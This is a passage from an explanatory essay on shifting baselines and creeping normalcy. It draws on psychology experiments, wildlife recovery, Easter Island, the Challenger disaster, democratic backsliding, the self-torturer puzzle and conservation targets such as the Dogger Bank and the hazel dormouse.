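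The same thing happened with judgments that matter more. Participants judged 800 computer-generated faces, and as threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening. Others played members of an ethics committee and judged 240 research proposals. As unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Allen Parducci, who read the memoirs of the Russian exiles, also devised a theory that may explain the shift. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe it as a mixture of two comparisons: where an item lies between the extremes, and how it ranks among the items a person has seen. Number the shades from 0 (purple) to 100 (blue), and suppose that both comparisons count equally and that people call a dot blue if its score is above one half:

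score = ½ × (position in the range) + ½ × (share of dots that are less blue)

If every shade is equally common, a dot at 50 scores one half. If only 6 per cent of dots come from the blue half, a dot at 50 is bluer than 94 per cent of the others and scores 0.72, so the boundary for calling a dot blue moves down to about 35. The share of dots that people call blue then falls from 50 per cent to about 35 per cent, when by the old standard it would fall to 6 per cent. The equal weights are arbitrary, but the example shows how a large improvement can look like a small one.

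This is the same kind of moving standard that made repeated cold weeks unremarkable. Because it follows conditions as they change, it hides improvements as well as declines. When Levari and colleagues reversed the experiment and made blue dots more common, participants called fewer of the borderline dots blue. They tested this reversal only with dots, but if judgments of conduct change in the same way, people will excuse more as misconduct spreads, which would be a form of creeping normalcy.

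A growing category is also not enough to make people perceive a decline. In the example, people still see fewer blue dots than before. To conclude that things are getting worse, they would also need to remember the past as better than it was or keep hearing bad news.

The colour result has held up in two further experiments, reported in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*. It is less certain how widely the effect applies. Albrecht and Spektor cite work in which the shift appeared when people judged women's bodies but not men's, and a 2022 study by Levari in which it shrank or disappeared once the rare category included more extreme examples. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast the shift with the well-established finding that people doing visual searches miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In August 2026, *Prevalence-induced concept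 change*, a page on FORRT's open-science site, still listed a researcher looking for collaborators to replicate the 2018 study.

### Animals that come back

When wildlife recovers, people's idea of a normal population sometimes rises with it and sometimes does not. Hunters had reduced the northern elephant seal to perhaps 20 animals by the 1880s. Mexico and the United States protected it in the 1920s, and there are now more than 200,000. Roman, Dunphy-Daly and colleagues (2015), in *Lifting baselines to address the consequences of conservation success*, note that people on the Pacific coast now see these seals as ordinary, whereas an encounter would have astonished many older biologists early in their careers. Newcomers who take the seals for granted do not notice the recovery because, like young fishers who do not notice a decline, they never saw the earlier population.

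Some people who grew up on Cape Cod, in Massachusetts, regard grey seals as an invasive species and blame them for poor fishing and for attracting sharks. Grey seals once formed large colonies along the coast, but hunting and government bounties almost eliminated them, and in the 1980s people rarely saw one. At one colony, the number of pups then grew from six in 1990 to 2,095 in 2008. The coast seems overrun to people who judge it by their childhood, when seals were rare, but it is returning to what was normal in earlier centuries.

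Roman and colleagues use "lifting baselines" both for this kind of upward shift and for deliberate efforts to cause one. Their evidence that people resent the seals consists of news reports, a proposed cull in Canada and the illegal shooting of six animals. They cite no survey of what residents consider normal. People do not always resent a recovery. Floridians, for example, generally view alligators favourably, which hunters had nearly wiped out by the 1960s. Recoveries are also far from universal. Of 92 marine mammal populations in one analysis, 42 per cent were increasing, 10 per cent were decreasing and the rest had no clear trend.

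### Less evidence for decline than for improvement

People may also need less evidence to conclude that something is getting worse than that it is getting better. Ed O'Brien and Nadav Klein, of the University of Chicago, reported this pattern in ten studies in 2017. According to Jacobs's *Negativity Can Be Pretty Human, Turns Out*, 239 participants read about gradual changes in areas such as sport and said how many signs would convince them that a change was lasting. They needed fewer bad performances to decide that a good player had declined than good performances to decide that a poor player had improved.

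In another study, researchers showed 500 people the same ambiguous graph, supposedly of the American economy since the 1950s. They told half that it suggested gradual improvement and the other half that it suggested decline. Those told it suggested decline were more inclined to see a real trend instead of noise.

Such a double standard can produce imaginary declines from chance alone. Suppose a man follows something that varies from year to year, in a normal distribution around a constant average. He declares a decline after any year at least one standard deviation below the average, but an improvement only after a year at least two standard deviations above it. He will see decline in about 16 per cent of years and improvement in about 2.3 per cent, so he will see decline about seven times as often.

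Related studies have found similar results, though most are by O'Brien and his colleagues. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why It's So Hard to Shake a Bad First Impression* describes a companion study in which participants read about a co-worker week by week and decided sooner that the person's character had declined than that it had improved. *Losing Sight of Piecemeal Progress* reports fourteen experiments with 10,556 people, who tended to dismiss partial improvement as "all the same" if it fell short of complete reform. *Exploring asymmetries in self-concept change after discrepant feedback*, by an independent team, Brotzeller and Gollwitzer (2024), found that bad feedback changed people's view of themselves more than good feedback did. This is similar to the 2017 result but is not a replication of it.

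For judgments of character, another possible explanation is that people form more good impressions than bad ones to begin with, which Sanbonmatsu (2022) suggests is partly why good impressions change more often. This could not explain the two readings of an identical graph.

People are quick to diagnose decline, but fishers and city dwellers can still miss it if they don't know the starting point. O'Brien and Klein's participants knew it because the researchers had told them that the player used to be good. A young fisher who has never heard of the paddlefish has no starting point, so even a very low threshold for decline will not help. O'Brien (2024) has since proposed that the threshold also depends on whether responding to the change seems worthwhile. On that view, a fisher who would have to give up a season's income might demand more evidence of a decline than a reader of scenarios would.

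### What predicts each mistake

Comparing these cases with fisheries and weather suggests which conditions favour each mistake. However, the studies cover different subjects and differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one condition.

| Condition | Favours a missed decline | Favours an imagined decline |
|---|---|---|
| Idea of the past | None, or one formed in recent years | A flattering memory |
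| Source of information about the present | Personal experience of a place that has already changed | News about strangers |
| Shared story | Nobody talks about the loss | Everyone says that things are getting worse |
| Category | Loosens as bad conditions spread | Widens as bad cases become rare |
| Count | Missing or ignored | Missing or ignored |

Without a count, people can go on missing a real decline or perceiving one that did not happen. Fishers in the Gulf of California had no long record of grouper, and nobody keeps a yearly count of kindness. A vague category also lets people's standards move in either direction. Which mistake they make seems to depend more on what they believe about the past and which stories they hear. Fishers on the Yangtze heard little about the paddlefish and forgot it, while Americans have heard about moral decline for at least seventy years.

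Second-hand information can therefore help people notice a real decline or make them perceive one that did not happen. An old fisher's account of the tuna he used to net corrects a young fisher's baseline, but a nightly report of crimes in distant cities may give viewers a false idea of their neighbours. With climate change, people get used to the weather while hearing in the news that it is changing. That may be one reason surveys find a less consistent gap between generations for climate than for fish.

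## Whether small steps make people accept what they would refuse at once

People sometimes know that things have got worse and put up with it anyway. Writers often call this creeping normalcy too, though Diamond used the term for a standard that drifts almost unnoticed.

To show that small steps make people tolerate what they would otherwise refuse, researchers have to bring one group to a bad state gradually and another to the same state at once, then see whether the first group objects less. They also have to check that the first group noticed the change. Otherwise they may only have measured another kind of change blindness.

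### The last palm on Easter Island

The best-known case comes from *Easter's End* (Diamond, 1995), an essay that describes how the people of Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, wiped out their forest within a few centuries and how their society then fell into chaos and cannibalism. In Diamond's account, the population had dropped to a quarter and then a tenth of its former size by around 1700. He asked what the islanders could have been thinking when they cut down the last palm.

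In *The Lessons of Easter Island*, Diamond suspects that the island's forest did not disappear in one dramatic moment. In his account, forest cover changed too little from year to year for most people to notice, and only old people who remembered their childhoods could have recognised the difference. He also supposes that the carvers, bureaucrats and chiefs whose jobs depended on felling trees would have overridden anyone who warned against it.

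These explanations partly conflict. If powerful people overrode the warnings, somebody had noticed the loss, and the felling continued because it served those in charge. That could happen without any change in what people considered normal. The islanders left no readable account of what they thought about their trees, so Diamond could only guess how much each explanation contributed.

The collapse is now in serious doubt. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, studied the genomes of 15 islanders who lived between 1670 and 1950. A population crash leaves later generations with less varied genes, but the team found no sign of a crash, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Easter Island population collapse never happened* (2024). Their analysis showed steady population growth from the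 thirteenth century until Europeans arrived in 1722. Fifteen genomes might not reveal a brief or modest fall in numbers, but a fall to a tenth, as in Diamond's account, should be much easier to detect.

Archaeologists reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Binghamton University's *Resilience, not collapse* describes how Robert DiNapoli, Carl Lipo and their colleagues used radiocarbon dates as a measure of human activity and fitted four models of population change to the dates. All four showed growth until 1722. After that, two showed a possible plateau and two showed a possible decline.

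People were probably not the only cause of the forest's disappearance on Rapa Nui. Hunt and Lipo (2025), in *Reassessing the role of Polynesian rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui*, modelled the effect of the rats that settlers brought to the island, where palm nuts were plentiful. In the model, the rats could reach 11.2 million within 47 years, and they ate 95 per cent of the seeds, enough to stop the palms from regenerating. Starting from a single pair, the rats would need to increase by only about 39 per cent a year to reach that number. However, 11.2 million rats on 64 square miles is about 675 per hectare, so the figure is better read as what the model allows than as an estimate of the actual population. Other researchers have argued that the rats' role was negligible, while Hunt and Lipo hold that rats and human clearing combined to destroy the forest.

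The rats also make the last palm less important. The trees took about 70 years to mature and could live for 500, according to Binghamton University's *Rats played major role in Easter Island’s deforestation, study reveals*. If rats had eaten every nut from a certain year onwards, young trees already growing would have kept replacing the old ones for another 70 years. Islanders could have lived their whole lives beside a forest that looked healthy but was producing no new seedlings.

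Lipo argues that losing the forest was sad but not disastrous, because the islanders' food depended on cleared land and palm trunks were useless as timber for canoes or houses. Diamond, by contrast, believed that the loss of timber for canoes ended offshore fishing. If Lipo is right, the islanders may have accepted the change because they preferred gardens to palms. The forest vanished over several centuries, partly through human action, but the case does not show that a society drifted into ruin without noticing.

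### Cheating a little more each time

Researchers can control the size of the steps in an experiment, but not in historical cases. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), 76 people looked at pictures of a jar that held about $10 in pennies. Each picture came with an estimate of the amount, and participants could approve it only by signing a statement that it was within 10 per cent of the true amount. They earned 4 per cent of every estimate they approved, but a computer checked one decision in ten, and they were fined $5 if they had approved a bad estimate.

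One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to about $14. The other saw the estimates rise by 40 cents a round until they reached the same level. Both groups then judged the same six inflated estimates. The gradual group approved 52 per cent of them and the abrupt group 24 per cent. Greed explains little of this, because approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents but lost an average of 50 cents in fines.

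Two of the follow-up experiments help show whether people missed the inflation or tolerated it. In one, 74 participants gave their own estimates after twelve rounds and earned money for accuracy. The gradual group averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group $10.23, so the rising figures had raised the gradual group's estimates, but only about a quarter of the way to $14. In the other, 65 participants earned a dollar for each correct decision, so they had no reason to be lenient. The gradual group still approved 19 per cent of the inflated estimates, compared with 3 per cent in the abrupt group. Taken at face value, these results suggest that gradual change partly escapes people's notice and partly makes them more lenient.

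But the results are now in doubt. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators report on their joint papers, Max Bazerman states that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had the raw data. In February 2025 he added that a direct replication he took part in, of a representative study from the paper, did not confirm the original result, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. *Clusterfake*, a post on Data Colada, a blog by researchers who investigate suspect data, had already questioned the data in another paper by Gino, Bazerman and others. Gino has denied falsifying data.

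Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015), in *The slippery slope*, ran four experiments, each with several rounds, on how people's own cheating grows. Big Think quotes their account of one in which half the participants cheated when each problem was worth 25 cents, and 60 per cent cheated in the last round, when each was worth $2.50. Among people who had been unable to cheat until the last round, only about 30 per cent did. Small steps may not have caused this difference, because the gradual group had also had two rounds to practise cheating and find that nothing happened. A third group that could cheat for $2.50 from the start would have separated the effect of small steps from the effect of practice.

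There is some evidence that practice alone is enough to make people tell bigger lies. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, describe a brain-imaging study by Garrett and colleagues (2016) in which the temptations came in random order and did not grow. People's lies grew anyway, while activity weakened in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion.

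Reeck and Ariely also reanalysed an experiment by Welsh's team in which 92 people saw dots on either side of a line and had to say which side had more. One answer paid better whether or not it was true. Some participants had gradually more opportunities to cheat over 50 rounds, while others had them only in the last five. In those five rounds, 26.1 per cent of the gradual group (12 people) cheated every time, compared with 6.5 per cent of the abrupt group (three people). Just before these rounds, the researchers had asked participants how far they agreed with excuses for choosing the wrong side. Agreement with these excuses accounted for part of the difference between the groups, but the evidence for that link was only just statistically significant.

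Reeck and Ariely ran a similar experiment with 79 people and asked them afterwards to judge their own conduct. Those who had become constant cheats rated their behaviour as less accurate and less ethical than the others rated theirs. Both groups condemned constant cheating about equally when the researchers described it in general terms. The cheats seem to have kept their standard but stopped applying it to themselves, which a shifted baseline cannot explain. Attention still made a difference. When the screen showed a running count of left and right answers, 10.3 per cent of participants became constant cheats, compared with 45 per cent when it showed only their earnings.

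Data Colada has also reported fabricated data in a field experiment that Dan Ariely supervised, but was not sure who was responsible. This is a reason to be cautious about his work with Reeck, although Welsh's team collected the data comparing gradual and abrupt change.

Small steps can also make bad conduct less likely. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments using a five-round auction game, which Jacobs describes in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*. Players were more likely to commit severe corruption when given the chance directly than after committing minor corruption. The payoffs were the same, and players' opinions of the acts did not explain the difference. In the Association for Psychological Science's *When a "Golden Opportunity" to Bribe Arises, It's Hard to Pass Up*, Nils Köbis suggests that people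 may be reluctant to act corruptly repeatedly in quick succession. Someone who feels guilty about every bribe, whatever its size, would feel less guilt by paying one large bribe than several small ones.

The two sets of findings are compatible if the effect of small steps depends on whether people get used to their guilt or grow tired of it. However, Welsh and Köbis studied people who profited from their own misconduct, whereas creeping normalcy is mainly about a public that watches conditions deteriorate. Gino and Bazerman did put participants in the position of onlookers, but their result failed to replicate.

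### When a safe return counts as proof

Engineers at the American space agency NASA had for years measured, discussed and written reports on the fault that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986. The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how they came to accept the fault in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), and called the process the "normalization of deviance".

The fault lay in the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage these rings, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers investigated, concluded that a ring could lose more material and still seal the joint, and judged the risk acceptable. Later damage of the same kind fell within the range they had approved. When a flight came back with worse damage, they investigated again and widened the range. Each time the shuttle returned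 despite damage, they took that as evidence that the next anomaly would be safe too.

Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules and had not knowingly put lives in danger. The engineers compared each damage report with the ones before it, but an outsider who compared the 1985 reports with the original design might have been alarmed.

A safe return is evidence of safety, but it is much weaker evidence than it feels. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Twenty-four flights had returned safely before *Challenger*'s last. If the engineers were right, the probability of that record was

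0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79

If the managers were right, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row was almost 1, so those flights favoured their figure over the higher estimate of risk by only about 1.3 to 1. Even with a risk of 1 in 25 per flight, 24 safe returns in a row would happen 38 per cent of the time. But the damaged rings were direct evidence that the joint did not work as its designers had intended.

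Not everyone had come to accept the risk. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because the forecast was far colder than for any earlier flight. NASA officials challenged them, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. This seems similar to the islanders' warnings as Diamond imagined them, since Thiokol depended on NASA for business. Vaughan argued that schedule pressure had affected people more by shaping what they regarded as normal than by tempting them to break rules.

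Her account shows in detail how experts can accept a danger they have seen, but it cannot show how often this leads to disaster, because any organisation that runs complicated machinery has to tolerate some anomalies and nobody writes a history of the harmless ones. NASA did repeat the pattern. Foam had fallen from the shuttle's fuel tank on many flights before a piece fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003, and the investigators drew on Vaughan's work to explain why managers had stopped treating the foam loss as a threat.

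### Political rights and privacy

The erosion of democracy is one of the closest precedents for humans losing agency, including by delegating to AI step by step. *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding* (2023), by Edoardo Grillo and Carlo Prato, offers a theory of how shifting expectations could make that erosion easier. In their model, citizens judge a leader against what they have come to expect. A leader who attacks democratic norms lowers those expectations and can then exceed them by doing less damage than citizens now expect.

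Suppose citizens rate the independence of their courts at 100. The government threatens changes that would reduce it to 50, then settles for changes that reduce it to 80. Citizens have lost 20 points compared with the original courts, but gained 30 compared with what they had feared. Their relief may make the leader more popular, and only citizens who care about the courts would feel it. The theory is consistent and fits the psychology of moving standards, but a model cannot show that voters behave this way.

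In *In the Mood for Democracy?* (2020), Christopher Claassen combined surveys from 135 countries over up to 30 years and found that support for democracy tended to rise after democracy weakened and fall after it grew stronger. If people got used to weaker democracy, their support might instead decline with it. Yuehong Cassandra Tai, Yue Hu and Frederick Solt pointed out in *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty* (2022) that Claassen had treated uncertain estimates of public support as exact. Once they allowed for the uncertainty, the evidence for his pattern disappeared. The surveys therefore don't clearly support either normalization or a backlash. The survey questions were also mainly about democracy as a system, which people may value highly without noticing how much of it their own country has lost.

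Voters may also recognise an abuse and accept it for the sake of something else. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between hypothetical candidates. Only a small fraction put democratic principles ahead of their party or preferred policies. The others did not need gradual steps to accept an undemocratic position, because the experiment presented it openly and all at once.

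*Silent Listeners* (2013), a privacy study by Fred Stutzman, Ralph Gross and Alessandro Acquisti, followed 5,076 Facebook users from 2005 to 2011. The users made less of their personal information public over time, until changes that Facebook introduced around 2010 partly reversed the trend. The early decline is the opposite of what we would expect if they had simply got used to exposure. Meanwhile, they shared more with their friends on the site, and therefore also with Facebook, advertisers and outside apps. They seem to have guarded against strangers but overlooked these other audiences, which suggests a failure to notice exposure more than a growing tolerance of it.

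Experiments on requests give mixed results too. In the best-known study, *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian housewives to let a team of men spend two hours going through their cupboards to list the household products they used. About 53 per cent agreed if they had earlier answered a few questions about soap, compared with 22 per cent of those who heard only the large request. But people can also become more likely to agree to a request after refusing a larger one. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to take young offenders to the zoo for an afternoon. Half agreed if they had first refused to volunteer every week for two years, compared with 17 per cent of those asked only about the zoo.

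In *The Impact of Relative Standards on the Propensity to Disclose* (2012), Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein asked people whether they had done various embarrassing or improper things. Participants admitted to more when the questions began with the most intrusive and became milder than when they grew gradually more intrusive. People apparently compared each question with the ones before it, so an ordinary question seemed harmless after a shocking one, while increasingly intrusive questions made them more guarded. The same kind of comparison with recent experience makes a slow decline hard to notice, but here it made people resist the small steps.

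### The self-torturer

Small steps can lead even someone who notices everything and never lowers a standard to an outcome they would refuse. The philosopher Warren Quinn gave the classic example in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000 (agony). Once a week he may compare all the settings, then must either stay where he is or move up by one. Each move up earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently go back.

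Adjacent settings feel the same to him, so each week he has a good reason to take the money and move up. After 1,000 moves he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0. He gets into this trouble because he decides by comparing each setting only with the next, even though he has forgotten nothing and could feel the difference between his present setting and 0 every week.

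If he could give each setting a single value V that took account of both pain and money, this would be impossible, because

V(1000) − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(1000) − V(999)]

The left side is negative because he would rather be at 0 than at 1,000. At least one step on the right must therefore be negative too, and he should refuse that step. But he prefers taking each step to not taking it, so his preferences are circular.

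Quinn thought the man could keep these preferences, but should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it, even though one more step will look worthwhile when he gets there. It is hard to explain why he should follow an old plan when he would now rather do something else, because many philosophers hold that a rational person always chooses the best remaining option.

In *Self Torture and Group Beneficence* (1997), Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy deny that the steps are all harmless. If avoiding the final agony is worth $20 million to the man, each of the 1,000 steps does him on average $20,000 worth of harm, and he is paid only $10,000 for it. He may be unable to feel that harm when he compares neighbouring settings, but it can exist without his feeling it. Quinn's defenders can answer that pain is by nature something a person feels, so if two settings feel the same,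 it is unclear what the extra pain would be.

In *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (2006), Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore argue that when two options are almost the same in one respect, people tend to ignore that respect and decide by another. This saves a shopper from weighing a trivial difference in quality when one product is much cheaper. The self-torturer applies the same rule a thousand times, and the differences he ignores add up. On this account, he has made an ordinary mistake, which he could avoid by comparing his setting with 0.

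Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), think the man can reason perfectly well and still face the problem. He wants a life reasonably free of pain, and that aim has no exact boundary. No single step ruins such a life, just as no single afternoon off prevents someone from finishing a book. He may therefore take any particular step but not all of them, so he has to stop somewhere even though no setting is clearly the right one.

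Chrisoula Andreou applied the puzzle to pollution in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2006). A community may care about its health and surroundings, yet find that each further bit of pollution does too little harm to outweigh its benefit. Andreou argues that the problem could arise even in a community whose members all wanted the same thing, though disagreement between polluters and their victims makes it worse.

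## How shifted baselines enter science and policy, and how they can be corrected

Quinn advised the self-torturer to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. Conservation agencies do something similar when they set a target for a species or a protected area. But if the people setting the target don't know what used to live there, they may set it far too low, and it can remain in an official plan after all of them are gone.

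### Ten years of data for the Dogger Bank

The Dogger Bank is a shallow sandbank in the North Sea, about 100 kilometres off north-east England. It covers 17,600 square kilometres and was once famous for its fish. In 2012 the Joint Nature Conservation Committee, which advises the British government, used data less than ten years old to assess the UK's part of the bank, and based its conservation objectives on the results. Plumeridge and Roberts (2017), in *Conservation targets in marine protected area management suffer from shifting baseline syndrome*, compared those objectives with two centuries of records.

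In 1840 one boat could catch about a ton of halibut there in a day. Between 2006 and 2009, all the boats working the UK part of the bank together landed an average of 2.1 tonnes a year. Cod landings fell from 5,287 tonnes in 1913 to about 114 tonnes a year in 2006–2009, a drop of 98 per cent, although the paper's summary table lists 84 per cent. The modern figures cover only the UK part of the bank and come from a time of tight cod quotas, so they may exaggerate the decline in fish stocks. But modern boats are far better at catching fish, which would hide part of the decline.

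Much of the older evidence is testimony that fishermen and merchants gave to official inquiries between the 1860s and the 1890s, and some of them had reasons to exaggerate. Line fishermen blamed trawlers for their poor catches and wanted Parliament to restrict trawling. One said that an hour's fishing used to bring in 800 to 1,000 haddock and now brought in 30 or 40 on the same ground. Trawlermen told the same inquiry that the bank had more fish than ever. Both groups may have described their own catches truthfully, since the trawlers were still finding new ground. The commissioners saw that total landings were rising and concluded that the supply of fish was not shrinking, but they overlooked the evidence they had of how many more boats it now took to land those fish.

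The bank clearly used to hold far more fish than the 2012 objectives allowed for, but it is less clear that forgetting explains those objectives. Jones objects that the historical baseline comes from unsystematic testimony that can't be compared directly with modern data. The objectives may also reflect the European Habitats Directive, which protects listed habitats and species. The UK designated this site for its sandbanks, not for cod or halibut, so officials who knew all about the halibut of 1840 might have written the same objectives. Old records could not have given them a full target for the seabed either, because the earliest samples of its animals date from the 1920s, after decades of intensive trawling.

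Dogger Bank received strong protection despite its modest objectives. The MMO's *Dogger Bank SAC Decision Document* explains that the law also required the regulator to control any fishing likely to damage the site. In June 2022, a ban on bottom trawls and dredges took effect across the UK part of the bank. The choice of what to protect still matters. In a response about other offshore sites, the Institute of Fisheries Management (IFM, 2025) complained that the government was still protecting particular features instead of whole sites. It wanted a ban on all industrial fishing at those sites, including midwater trawling.

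Scientists can also build a shifted baseline into an experiment. Plumeridge and Roberts criticise a study of scallop dredging in Cardigan Bay, off Wales, which found that the seabed recovered quickly. Boats had dredged the study area commercially only five years earlier, so even the plots that the researchers left undredged for comparison were probably already damaged. The study could show how fast a damaged seabed returns to that condition after more dredging, but not how dredging affects an intact one. The authorities relied on the study when they reopened parts of the bay to dredging, so the shifted baseline influenced a decision more directly here than in the Dogger Bank case.

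In *Recovering what?*, Gilchrist, Glentworth and Thornhill call it "institutional" shifting baseline syndrome when people write a degraded state into law or policy and their successors work from the text. Their example is the UK's national parks, where policy favours a familiar landscape. In one survey, 75 per cent of visitors to the Peak District gave the "naturalness" of its heather moors as a key reason for coming, although people created those moors by grazing, burning and cutting. Visitors may learn a false baseline in the park and later oppose attempts to change the landscape.

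### The dormouse and the ten-year rule

An official rule can also shift a baseline by moving it forward every year. The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, the leading register of threatened species, for example, classes a species as Endangered if its numbers have fallen by more than half in ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, and as Vulnerable if they have fallen by more than 30 per cent over the same period.

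Scopes, Goodwin and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting baselines for species in chronic decline and assessment of conservation status*, applied the rule to the hazel dormouse in Britain. Volunteers have counted dormice in woodland nest boxes for decades, and at 552 sites the number of adults fell by 78 per cent between 1994 and 2020. The average loss was 5.7 per cent a year. A ten-year window contains nine yearly steps, so at that rate

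loss within any window = 1 − 0.943⁹ ≈ 41%

loss after 40 years = 1 − 0.943⁴⁰ ≈ 90%

Nine tenths of the dormice would be gone, but the population would not have halved within any single window. A species must decline by at least 7.4 per cent a year to qualify as Endangered under this rule. At 7 per cent a year, it would lose more than 99.9 per cent of its numbers in a century without ever qualifying. The same problem arises when fishers with 20 years' experience each see only a third of the stock disappear.

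The Red List's short window suits its purpose, which is to identify species at risk of dying out soon. Other rules apply once a species has a very small population or range. Scopes and colleagues object that governments often use the list to set priorities, and that saving a species is easier and cheaper before it becomes rare.

Measuring decline over a long period can also make recent losses look small. Dormouse counts fell by 27 per cent between 2015 and 2020 alone. Yet an earlier analysis had put the decline since 1994 at 72 per cent by 2014, so a figure of 78 per cent by 2020 suggests that the losses had nearly stopped. The change looks small because it is measured against the 1994 population rather than the much smaller one that remained.

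The dormouse's category even depends on which statistical model is used. For 2011–2020, Scopes and colleagues' main model gave a fall of 47 per cent, which makes the species Vulnerable. Another model that they considered valid gave 53 per cent, which would make it Endangered. In *Hazel dormice have declined by 70% since 2000, new report finds* (2023), the People's Trust for Endangered Species, which runs the counts, called for the species to be classed as Endangered.

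### Whether perception changes decisions

If shifted baselines weaken conservation, people unaware of a decline should be less willing to act on it. McClenachan, Matsuura and colleagues (2018), in *Shifted Baselines Reduce Willingness to Pay for Conservation*, surveyed 422 residents of Okinawa, Japan, about coral reefs. Participants said how the coral and fish had changed over the past ten years, then chose between imaginary futures, with or without protected areas, that would cost them different amounts. From these choices, the researchers estimated that people who had perceived a decline would pay $256.80 a year for a protected area that met certain goals, compared with $102.50 for people who had not.

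The difference is large, but it may not come from people's baselines. People who love reefs are more likely to notice that they are deteriorating and to want to protect them. This explanation fits the finding that the extra money reflected mainly a general preference for having a protected area, whatever it achieved. The researchers instead suggest that people value recovering something they have lost more than gaining something new. To separate the two explanations, they would have had to tell a randomly chosen group of participants about the decline and see whether that group offered more. The payments were also hypothetical, and ten years is too short to test what people know about the reefs of their grandparents' time.

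The British bird survey has the same limitation, since the older people who saw more need for action may have cared more about birds to begin with.

Members of the public rarely set conservation targets, so the beliefs of those who do should matter more. Jones and colleagues (2021) asked 44 professionals and volunteers who managed reserves in England how many of each of six bird species their reserve held now, how many it could hold at most, and how many it should aim for. They found no significant effect of experience on any of the three numbers. Experience was related to the priority respondents gave a species in only one case, and there the pattern suggested that the baseline had risen.

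This is the most direct test of Pauly's worry about professionals, and the result counted against it. But the study could detect a shifted baseline only if experienced and inexperienced staff disagreed. If all the staff at a reserve rely on the same counts, and those counts began after most of the birds had gone, the staff will agree on a low target. The interviews suggest that managers don't forget what their predecessors knew, but the records they share may still start too late.

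The evidence linking perception to policy is thin. It consists of two surveys that found correlations, a small study of managers that found no effect, and case studies in which other causes could explain the decision. Jones also finds little evidence that the syndrome affects policy. Nobody seems to have shown that officials who learned about an earlier state set different targets from those who did not.

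### Old records and photographs

The most obvious way to correct a shifted baseline is to find out what used to be there. Loren McClenachan did this in 2009 by estimating the size of the fish in photographs of tourists posing with their day's catch in Key West, Florida, between 1956 and 2007. The average weight fell from 19.9 kilograms to 2.3, and small snappers replaced the large groupers and sharks of the 1950s. The price of a fishing trip did not fall accordingly. Perhaps the customers didn't know what earlier visitors had caught, or were paying mainly for a day at sea.

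People photograph their best fish, so the pictures exaggerate the typical catch. But people have always done this, which makes comparisons between decades fairly sound unless the boats changed where they fished. The pictures are also easy to understand. Someone who would ignore a table of catches can see at once that the fish are bigger than the child standing next to them in one picture but not in another.

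Natural remains can sometimes replace missing written records or photographs. For *Overcoming Shifting Baselines*, Lilkendey, Hegg and colleagues (2025) examined 213 ear bones from snapper caught in northern New Zealand over 800 years, many of them from old Māori rubbish heaps. These bones grow in layers whose chemistry depends on the surrounding water. The layers show that snapper used to spend more time in estuaries, where the water is less salty. The team links the change to New Zealand's industrialisation and proposes a return to the earlier behaviour as a sign of successful restoration. When the change happened is uncertain, because there are no samples between the eighteenth century and 1975, and only five from the two centuries before that gap.

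Records can correct both main kinds of forgetting, between generations and within one person's lifetime. A young fisher can learn from them what catches were like before his time, and an old one who believes catches have always been poor can check his own logbook.

### Reconstructing a lost population

Old evidence is usually patchy, so researchers have developed methods for combining it. In *Unshifting the baseline* (2019), Ana Rodrigues and colleagues proposed a framework that classifies each population by how far it is from the state it would be in if people had never affected it. They demonstrated it on the bowhead whale, which people have hunted at different times in different seas. Assessors can use whatever archaeological, hunting or ecological evidence exists for a given population. The framework's advantage over the ten-year rule is that it still counts a whale population as depleted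 if hunters greatly reduced it centuries ago, even if its numbers are stable today.

But the state without people is an estimate, and it can depend heavily on assumptions. A simple way to work back from hunting records is

original number = present number + number killed − natural increase

Suppose hunters killed 100,000 seals and 20,000 remain. If births exceeded natural deaths by 30,000 over the period, there were originally 90,000 seals. If the excess was 70,000, there were 50,000. Even with perfect hunting records, the estimate of the original population depends on how fast the seals bred.

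Reconstructing a past population does not always reveal a loss. Jones describes a study by Foley and Lynch (2020), who combined harvest records for Antarctic fur seals on South Georgia with a population growth model. They concluded that the seals are now about as numerous as they were before hunting began. Reconstruction can therefore correct the assumption that every animal used to be more common, as well as the assumption that nothing has changed.

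### Fixed years and yes-or-no tests

A government can stop a baseline from moving by fixing it to a specific year. England's official targets are for dormice to live again in all 49 counties where they were known in 1885, and for their numbers to return to the 1993 level. By Scopes and colleagues' figures, the second target means increasing the population from about 757,000 to more than 3.4 million, so it would have to double within ten years and then double again.

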